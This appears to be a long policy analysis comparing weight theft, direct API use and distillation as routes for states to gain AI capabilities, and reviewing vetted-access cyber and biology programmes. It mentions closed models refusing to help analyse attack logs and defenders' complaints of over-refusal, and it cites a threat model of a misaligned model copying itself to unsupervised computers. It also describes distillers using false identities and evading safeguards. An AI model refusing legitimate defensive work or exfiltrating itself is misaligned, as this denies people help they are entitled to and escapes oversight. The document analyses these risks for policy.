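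Reuters reported in November that American officials had already raised the matter privately with the Chinese government, at meetings in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models. They support the view that the state welcomes the technique, but do not show that it directs the campaigns.

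### How much capability distillation transfers

The number of exchanges measures how much the distillers collected, but the effect on their models is much harder to establish. Anthropic believes the effect is large. It argues that distillation gives competitors powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them, and that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted. The American agencies go further and call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work. They consider DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

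Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because the company supports American limits on the export of advanced chips to China. China's progress with fewer chips makes those limits look less effective, but they look more effective if much of that progress came from American models. The claim may still be true, but Anthropic's disclosure does not measure the effect. A good test would train two copies of the same model, one with Claude's outputs and one without, and compare them. The accused developers are in the best position to run this test but have little reason to publish the result.

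The policy researchers Wildeford and Bearman share Anthropic's concern in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, and add a reason why even a modest transfer could matter. The distillers mostly want coding and agent skills, and companies now use coding agents to build AI. A developer that improves its coding model by distillation can use it to generate training data, write software and run experiments, so an early gain may lead to later ones. Wildeford and Bearman want the American government to sanction the companies involved, and they want providers to check who their customers are. Yet they admit that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed". Outputs from another model can interact unpredictably with a student model's existing training and sometimes fail to improve it at all. They also accept that Chinese companies make advances of their own.

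Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American research institute Ai2, objects to much of the alarm about distillation. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he points out that distillation is standard practice throughout the industry. Ai2's own Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI, answered "Partly." Hsiao (2026) noted in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models. Lambert does object to some Chinese developers using false identities and tricking models into revealing hidden reasoning, but he would call that abuse of an API rather than distillation.

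Lambert also explains why the effect is hard to trace. A developer may use GPT to create data for a small model that only turns scanned documents into clean text. The small model then processes a vast number of documents, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the resulting text. GPT contributed to the final model, but nobody can easily say how much. The same difficulty weakens confident claims on the other side, including the Chinese foreign ministry's insistence on self-reliance.

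He then passes on an argument from the technology writer Kevin Xu that reliance on distillation may hold China back, because a developer that always learns from the leader may never acquire the techniques it would need to take the lead. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time as providers became better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that Kratsios also said the copies do not reach the full capabilities of the originals.

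The two camps disagree less than their language suggests, and mostly about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Lambert agrees that stopping the abuse is important for keeping America's lead, and Wildeford and Bearman do not claim that distillation explains all of the progress. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

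The campaigns are some evidence that distillation is valuable, since companies made the effort to collect 151 million exchanges. But shared subscriptions and stolen cards keep the price low, so a developer might reasonably buy the exchanges even if they improved the final model only a little. The present evidence supports the fairly cautious conclusion that distillation helps a capable developer follow the leader more closely and cheaply, but provides less than the stolen weights would.

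### What happens to the safeguards

A student model learns few of its teacher's safeguards, because the distiller chooses questions about coding or mathematics that don't trigger refusals. The student is therefore trained on many skilled answers and hardly any refusals. Its developer can add restrictions, as DeepSeek apparently meant to do for political subjects, but these need not cover hacking or weapons.

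The teacher's safeguards still affect what the student can learn. If they keep exploits out of the answers, the distiller cannot train on those exploits, though the student may pick up some related ability from harmless answers. The three campaigns in Anthropic's February disclosure sought coding and tool use, not hacking or biology as such. Coding and tool use are useful for both legitimate software work and cyberattacks, so the Frontier Model Forum considers the distillation of advanced coding a cybersecurity risk.

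Once the student model is trained, its developer can give it to the state or publish its weights. Wildeford and Bearman cite studies of procurement documents in which the Chinese military requests tools based on DeepSeek's models, and of Russian military developers adapting Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. These studies show that armed forces want the Chinese models, but they cannot show how much of the models' usefulness came from American teacher models.

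Closing the distiller's accounts at this point only stops it from collecting more outputs. The provider cannot recall a trained student model, just as it cannot recall stolen weights. Legal and diplomatic action may make the next campaign more expensive, although writers at Lawfare doubted that Washington's April plan would deter the Chinese developers. The table compares the two routes through the service with theft.

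| | Weight theft | Direct use | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state gains | The complete model, which it can run in secret and retrain | Finished work, such as code, phishing campaigns or sorted intelligence | A separate model with some of the original's abilities |
| Do the safeguards survive? | No. The filters stay behind, and the thief can train away refusals | Yes, but some users get round them, and harmful work can look ordinary | Barely in the student, though they limit the answers it can learn from |
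| Can the provider revoke access? | No | Yes, but resellers replace closed accounts, and the state keeps earlier results | It can stop further collection but cannot recall the student |
| Can the provider see it? | It may detect the theft but cannot see later use | Yes, if it recognises the activity among its other traffic | It can see some of the collection, but not bought transcripts as such or the student's later use |

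## Whether guarding weights while selling wide access is consistent

Since a state can get so much through the service, it can look odd for a developer to spend heavily on guarding a model's weights while renting out the model itself. The charge of inconsistency has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers pay for strong weight security in order to deny a hostile state a dangerous capability.
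2. The state can get that capability through the public service.
3. Therefore, while the service stays open, expensive weight security achieves little.

The blog post *Distilling The Moat* (2026) makes a commercial version of this argument. It holds that distillation leaves AI companies with only a shallow advantage over their competitors. A competitor that already has its own model needs to copy only the abilities that model lacks.

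### Testing the premises

The first premise is true but incomplete, because weight security has other purposes. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists motives for theft, including selling the weights to other governments and publishing them for ideological reasons. It also includes the case of a misaligned model copying itself to computers where nobody supervises it. An account with the provider allows none of this, since a customer cannot resell or publish a file it does not have. Even if a state could get everything it wanted through the service, protecting the weights would still prevent these harms.

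The second premise is only partly true. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test and notes that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use. Someone who stole the weights could also remove the safeguards, but a customer would have to get past them.

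Customers also have no access to models that a company has not released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* gives the example of an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading mathematics competition months before its planned release. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of such internal models is the real danger to American interests, even though public models get most of the attention.

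The critics' conclusion follows only if the service gives the state nearly everything that the weights would. They are right, however, that protecting the weights does not restrict access to the service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which proposes a way to detect weights leaving a data centre, says that distillation "requires an entirely different set of defenses". A developer therefore has to protect both the weights and the service, and the value of each protection depends on the other.

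### A simple model of the two routes

A small model makes this dependence easier to see. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let *H* be the harm that would follow if a state had the full capability, *w* the chance that it steals the weights, and *a* the share of the capability that it gets through the service anyway. If the theft succeeds, the state has everything. If it fails, the state still has the share *a*. The expected loss is therefore

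*H*[*w* + (1 − *w*)*a*].

| Chance of theft (*w*) | Share through the service (*a*) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95*H* |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91*H* |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60*H* |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28*H* |

Securing the weights and restricting the service each make the other more valuable. Cutting the chance of theft, *w*, from 0.5 to 0.1 saves only 0.04*H* if the service gives away 90% of the capability, but 0.32*H* if it gives away 20%. Cutting the share the service gives away, *a*, from 0.9 to 0.2 saves 0.35*H* if *w* is 0.5, and 0.63*H* if *w* is 0.1.

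From the worst starting point in the table, the two measures would reduce the harm by 0.04*H* and 0.35*H* if each were taken alone, which adds up to 0.39*H*, but by 0.67*H* if both were taken. They reinforce each other because the developer keeps the capability from the state only if both routes fail, so the harm avoided is the product *H*(1 − *w*)(1 − *a*).

The model supports part of the critics' case. A developer with a leaky service should usually fix the service first, because better weight security alone would change little. But a small fraction of a large harm can still be worth preventing. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. If *H* were $200 billion, 0.04*H* would be $8 billion, and preventing that much harm would justify spending a lot on security.

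For a model that the developer has not released, *a* is zero, and the same cut in the chance of theft saves 0.4*H*. *Closing the AI Security Gap* uses this reasoning to propose "differential security", a stronger standard of protection for internal models that pose more risk than the best public one. It puts the leading companies' current security at about SL3, a level meant to stop criminals and insiders. If so, *w* is far from zero for a capable state.

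### What the model leaves out

The model treats *w* and *a* as independent, but serving the public makes theft easier, so closing the service lowers both. Closing it also pushes *w* up, because a state that can no longer rent what it needs has more reason to steal it. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicts that restricting the best American models will push Chinese companies to keep up by distillation "or any other means available to them". If cutting *a* from 0.9 to 0.2 led the state to try harder and *w* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the benefit of the restriction would fall from 0.35*H* to 0.19*H*. A developer that restricts access should therefore strengthen its weight security at the same time.

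The model also assumes that harm rises in proportion to capability. If an attack has ten difficult steps and the service will help with nine, a state whose own experts can do the tenth gets the whole attack, while a group without such experts may get nothing. So *a* is better understood as a share of the harm than of the AI model's skills, and it differs between adversaries.

Buying access to a model also differs from stealing its weights. A provider can monitor its customers and cut them off, which makes access less valuable to a state, but it also supplies the chips, which a thief would have to find elsewhere. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese thief could run a stolen model, but might struggle to run as many copies of it as American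 companies can.

The formula omits a third route, the theft of know-how. RAND identified 44 ways of attacking a developer's algorithmic insights. A rival could use those insights to train an equally capable model without accessing the weights or the service.

The formula also omits the benefits of wide access. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which restrictions on a capability may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. Safeguards hindered legitimate use at Hugging Face after an OpenAI model broke into its systems. The company examined the attack logs with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because leading closed models refused to help, according to a press report quoted in the comments on *Distilling The Moat*.

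### How much each adversary gets through the service

Nobody has published a figure for *a*. For hacking, a tester could estimate it by giving a model the same task twice, once with the safeguards disabled and once through an ordinary account, and comparing the results. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover only the case with safeguards disabled. The estimates below are therefore rough judgements.

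| | Hacking | Biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Large for everyday operations; small for attacks on hardened targets, if safeguards hold | Moderate, and very uncertain | Large for released models; none for unreleased ones |
| Rival developer | Moderate, through distillation | Little interest | Moderate to large for catching up; small for overtaking |
| Criminal | Small to moderate for the newest abilities; older ones are available elsewhere | Small if safeguards hold | Little interest |

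A state can already get a great deal of routine hacking work from the service, as the Russian-linked espionage campaign showed. It should get much less help with new exploits against hardened systems, because OpenAI withheld that ability from ordinary Astra users. That limit depends on the safeguards, and the help available would increase quickly if someone found a reliable way round them.

Distillation seems to pass on hacking ability less well than general ability. American agencies accuse the Chinese developer Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. By the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the best closed models in general ability when its weights came out. But it did much worse at hacking when NIST and AISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws, in this case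 41 in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, into complete exploits (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, NIST, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged about 76%, far ahead of Kimi K3. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, according to the assessment's conclusions as quoted in the comments on *Distilling The Moat*.

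Claude's safeguards may have kept exploits out of its answers, or Moonshot may have had little interest in hacking. Either way, a competitor with reportedly extensive access to the service gained little of the ability that makes such models dangerous.

Moonshot could have done more if it had held the weights. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that in the original technique of distillation, the student model learns to match the full probability distribution the teacher model assigns to possible next words. Distillers using an API usually train on finished text alone. Someone who held the weights could compute the full distribution for any question, without refusals or the risk of losing an account.

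Most criminals cannot steal well-guarded weights, so for them *w* is close to zero and the expected loss is about *Ha*. Weight security hardly matters against them unless a more capable thief publishes the weights it stole. Safeguards on the service matter a great deal, but only for abilities that criminals cannot get elsewhere, and open-weight models already provide some serious ones. For example, when Firefox's developers fix a flaw in the browser, the corrected code becomes public before the update reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes and produced working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because the model's weights are public, a criminal could do the same without stealing weights or opening an account with an AI service.

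**Biological weapons.** The evidence is thinner and mostly older. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Filters have a fair chance of recognising the direct instruction a novice needs, but a state's scientists can ask narrower questions that look like ordinary research. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This is a reason not to assume that the share is small, though it does not show that the service provides such help.

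Having a closed model may also have given little advantage in this area. Zhang cites OpenAI's tests from August 2025, in which the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open-weight models did about as well. However, these were written tests, and a weapons programme also needs materials, equipment and people who can use them.

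OpenAI's policy requires no safeguards against misuse for a model that reaches the High level only in AI self-improvement, so customers can openly ask such a model to write training code or run experiments. A rival developer can therefore get much of a released model's value as a research assistant by paying for access, though doing so reveals its work to a competitor.

It is less clear that this helps a rival overtake the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways for developers with little computing power to compete: innovating faster, copying others' innovations, and using rivals' models, for instance to generate training data. Only innovating faster gives them a chance of taking the lead, although catching up may make it easier to leap ahead later. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that data from leading models is very useful for giving a new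 model its first reasoning skills, but argues that Chinese developers would not slow down massively without it.

Stealing a model's weights would probably add the most when the model is unreleased, because a customer account wouldn't provide access to it. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes AI research five times faster inside OpenAI. A lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor, if it had enough chips.

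### How long until others match the model

Keeping a model closed denies others a capability only until somebody else develops it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the best public evidence on hacking. For each leading open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

AISI first tested models on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI then tested whole attacks in simulated networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far in it as Claude Opus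 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Across the two kinds of test, the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI trusts the upper figure less because it comes from a smaller set of tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-protected organisations. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied when AISI repeated the request. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long run cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek was less capable on the networks.

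In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability made that spring by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported that Moonshot's newest model, whose weights were released in November, matched a leading closed model from June on three new and better-defended networks. The gap was about five months, and AISI concludes that the lag "has broadly held".

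Other measurements roughly agree. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind on an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The lag is shorter in general ability. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and that several major open-weight releases since 2024 were roughly 2 to 6 months behind.

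All these measures cover the time from a closed model's public release until an open-weight model matches it. The developer may have had its model for months before release, which would make its real lead longer. A state may also have access to unreleased models from its own companies, which would shorten the lead over that state.

The lag before an equally capable open-weight model appears limits what both protections can achieve. Suppose the full capability would let a state do the same amount of harm every month. In the earlier illustration, closing both routes prevented 67% of the harm. That is 6.7 months' worth of harm if the lag is 10 months, but only 2.7 months' worth if it is 4 months, although the security costs just as much. Banerjee makes the same point about price, arguing that stolen weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

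Some writers think the lead is already too short to matter. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had closed the gap and that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be kept from malicious users. This was premature, since Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in July. Later results suggest that Uren was right about the general direction but about half a year early.

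### What a few months are worth

The calculation above counts only harm that the state would have done during the delay. A delay can also prevent later harm if defenders use it to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner calls the period between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can get ready.

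Toner argues that although the best models cost more to train every year, any given level of ability rapidly becomes cheaper to reproduce. An ability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years. Policies to permanently stop anyone from getting a model with a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would therefore have to become steadily more invasive while working less and less well. She prefers limited restrictions that delay access, combined with urgent work on defences, but doubts that even this will be enough if AI advances very quickly.

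A short delay is easiest to use against hacking, because a model that finds flaws can help to fix them almost as readily as it can exploit them. According to Just Security, this is why early access for defenders, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, suits cyber risks so well. But organisations have long taken weeks or months to install fixes, and some schools, hospitals and utilities run old systems for which no fix exists. Five months is very little time for a hospital that would have to replace its equipment, though it is a long time for the maker of a browser that updates itself.

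*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical flaws that came to light in October 2026. Lambert thought that more people and money were going into repairs, and took reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. But he also expected the rapid rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. Extra months can help defenders who are already overworked, though five may not be enough to finish the repairs.

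Biological defences take even longer. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for disease and developing broad-spectrum vaccines. Some of these can start quickly, but a new vaccine or a national monitoring system takes years. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a sudden jump in biological ability as plausible in the near future, and as especially dangerous because detection and countermeasures are both slow to expand. A few months' delay would therefore achieve less in biology than in hacking, unless preparation had begun well before the capability appeared.

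Toner limits her argument to fixed abilities and excludes races between states to have the best model. In such a race, the developer replaces its model every few months and protects each new one with the same security, so a state that can neither steal nor fully copy them stays behind. Strong weight security is therefore easier to justify as a way to keep a lead over rival states than as a way to keep any one ability from criminals permanently.

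### Weighing the two cases

The critics' case is strongest if developers cannot lower *a* very far. Distillers could spread their questions more thinly than they have so far. *Distilling The Moat* describes a network of about five million internet addresses that someone used to collect data from a software site, and calculates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude, spread across such a network, would have come to fewer than three per address. Much of what spies ask for also looks like ordinary office work. If *a* therefore stays near 0.9 and open-weight models catch up in half a year, very expensive weight security reduces harm only slightly and for a short time. The money might do more good spent on defences across society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues for this kind of resilience, and calls restrictions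 on the spread of AI brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint.

Defenders of the combination can answer that an average value of *a* is misleading. A state gets a large share of the useful but familiar abilities, such as coding and sorting documents. If the safeguards work, it gets a much smaller share of the abilities that put the model over a dangerous-capability threshold, and *H* is largest for those. Kimi K3's weak results in exploit development are consistent with this, though a single model is limited evidence. Unreleased models strengthen the case, because the developer needs good security for them whether or not it sells anything to the public.

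Protecting the weights also helps a developer correct mistakes about access. If it finds it has been giving away too much, it can change its filters or close accounts within days. It cannot recover what distillers have already collected, but it can withhold the rest, which is far more useful if nobody has taken the weights.

The charge of inconsistency therefore holds against a developer that sells a model with weak safeguards and presents its weight security as what keeps the model's abilities from hostile states. It does not hold if the safeguards keep the most dangerous abilities from customers, or if the security mainly protects models not yet on sale. Outsiders cannot easily tell which case applies to a particular company, because developers publish far more about how they protect their weights than about how much a determined state could get with an account.

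## Access for vetted users only

Under vetted access, a developer verifies who an applicant is and what they want to do, then relaxes the safeguards only for the accounts it approves. This is meant to keep the AI's most dangerous abilities from hostile customers while still letting defenders use it to find and repair flaws. In the earlier model, vetting should lower *a*, the share of the harm that a state or criminal can do through the service.

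Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict hacking abilities in this way. At first Anthropic invited a short list of partners, while OpenAI took applications.

### A partner list and an open application

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had no plans to sell to the public. It considered the model better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

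Anthropic offered the model to the members of Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, agreed to use it for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or roughly $2 million per organisation if shared equally, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, predicted that other companies would release similar models within 6 to 18 months.

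OpenAI, which already had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for selected users a week after Anthropic's announcement. It gave access to more organisations and individuals than Anthropic had, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model*. In August OpenAI expanded the programme under the name Daybreak and divided it into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialists who develop exploits or break into systems with permission.

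A short list lets the developer examine each member closely and choose those whose software has the most users. An open application process can reach researchers who work alone, but the developer has to judge strangers largely from documents.

Anthropic has since moved towards open applications. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. On October 6 Anthropic opened a three-tier programme to applicants, including individuals, and began moving Glasswing's members into the top tier. The table compares the tiers, based on the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help pages.

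| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | 25 users |
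| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, testing repairs | Astra keeps its standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | The newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval |

### What the companies check

An individual who applies to Anthropic must have a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it has certain security controls.

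For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that applicants already do this kind of work. A firm that tests its clients' defences can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for Specialized Access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has caused delays.

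OpenAI requires individuals to be adults with a paid plan and to pass a government ID check, which Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes. They must also sign in with a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present. Existing members had until October 1 to comply. Organisations go through a separate process.

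These checks should greatly hinder resellers that open thousands of accounts under fake names, which is the method used in the largest distillation campaigns. They are weaker against an intelligence service, which can set up a real company or recruit someone inside one.

Anthropic tries to allow for this by considering more than an applicant's identity. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several possible grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The two companies' programme pages do not report how many impostors have applied or how many the companies caught, so outsiders cannot measure how well the checks work.

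### Which safeguards the companies lift

Daybreak Blue removes the filters for hacking requests on some models but leaves their refusal training in place, while Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares access levels on advanced, high-risk requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and only 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

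Blue is more useful for routine defence, where filters often misclassify legitimate work as an attack. Many defenders had complained of high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A model that refuses less is not necessarily more skilled. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into complete exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than the specialised model under the standard step limit.

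OpenAI has kept Astra under tighter control than it first planned. Before Astra's release in September, OpenAI said it would open the model's advanced security uses to a small group of testers and then to Blue members. By November, only Red members had reduced refusals on Astra, though OpenAI was still working to extend this to Blue members.

Some limits apply in every tier. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage. Its biology safeguards still apply to users approved for security work. Both companies require members to have permission to test any system they do not own. OpenAI bans members from passing Daybreak on to their own customers. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work, such as a report that the firm's staff have reviewed.

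### Records and revocation

Vetted users usually give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and its security programme normally requires that people be able to review conversations that automated checks flag. Some organisations are exempt and can use the programme without Anthropic retaining their data. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak does not include such an exemption, so customers have to arrange one separately.

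Anthropic plans to let some businesses store these records in their own cloud systems. Automated monitoring would continue, but by default the customer would do any human review, as Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains. This should suit a bank or hospital with confidential data. Anthropic would also depend more on its customers to notice misuse by their own staff.

Both companies can withdraw access at their sole discretion. OpenAI's contract, which it published with its application form, allows it to suspend a customer without a refund. Customers must immediately report suspected misuse and are responsible for everything done with their credentials. If a breach of the terms harms someone else, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

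Individuals can also lose Daybreak access by switching off the required account security. To regain access, they must correct the problem and verify their identity again, and they may still be refused.

Mistakes are difficult to contest. After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from an unspecified number of individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It apologised but did not say whether the fault had let in people who should have been refused. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification. In a post on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing OpenAI's identity check but still being refused, and said support could not escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. Two companies can therefore reach opposite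 decisions about the same applicant, though one complaint is not enough to tell how common such errors are.

### The biomedical track

Both companies are extending vetted access to biology. Anthropic's public Fable models block professional biology and drug development questions because the answers could also help someone make a weapon, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The company worked with the US government to create the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists access to a Mythos model with fewer restrictions on biology. The first participants had enrolled by August, and by November Anthropic was inviting life science researchers to apply.

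OpenAI accepts applications from organisations through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and has a separate route to GPT-Rosalind, its model for advanced life sciences work. Applicants must show that the research fits their institution's mission. They must also have channels for reporting misconduct, controls to prevent staff from abusing their access, and a named person who watches for it. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for selected institutions, and the company also considers their biosafety controls.

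Neither company has published results from its vetted biologists comparable to those for software flaws, but Anthropic's own tests suggest what these biologists might gain. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Outside laboratories tested the designs and found that nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

The defensive case for vetted access is weaker for biology than for hacking. A drug company's research may be very valuable, but most of it does nothing to protect the public from a biological weapon. The exceptions, such as vaccines, are slow to reach people.

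### What vetted users found and fixed

Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. Most partners found hundreds each in their own software, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports 6,202 apparent flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*. At that point reviewers had confirmed 1,726 flaws as real and rated 1,094 of those as high or critical. One flaw, in the widely used encryption library wolfSSL, could have let attackers forge digital certificates and impersonate trusted services.

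Far fewer flaws had been repaired than found. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that by May 22 Anthropic had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and the projects had confirmed fixes for 97, about 6%. Only six weeks had passed since the launch, and the 97 do not include repairs that partners made to their own products. Still, Anthropic concluded that defenders were now limited by how fast people could verify, report and repair flaws, rather than by how fast they could find them. Admitting more users who can find flaws will therefore do less good unless somebody also helps with repairs.

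OpenAI has published less about its customers' results. Its own staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. An attacker could have combined the two. The staff also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. Google fixed the main V8 flaw, but OpenAI was still working with others on the operating system flaws when it announced the results. OpenAI also quotes an outside user, the security firm SpecterOps, which said the model took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed to finish over several weeks of occasional attempts. OpenAI chose this testimonial, which includes no count of flaws found or fixed.

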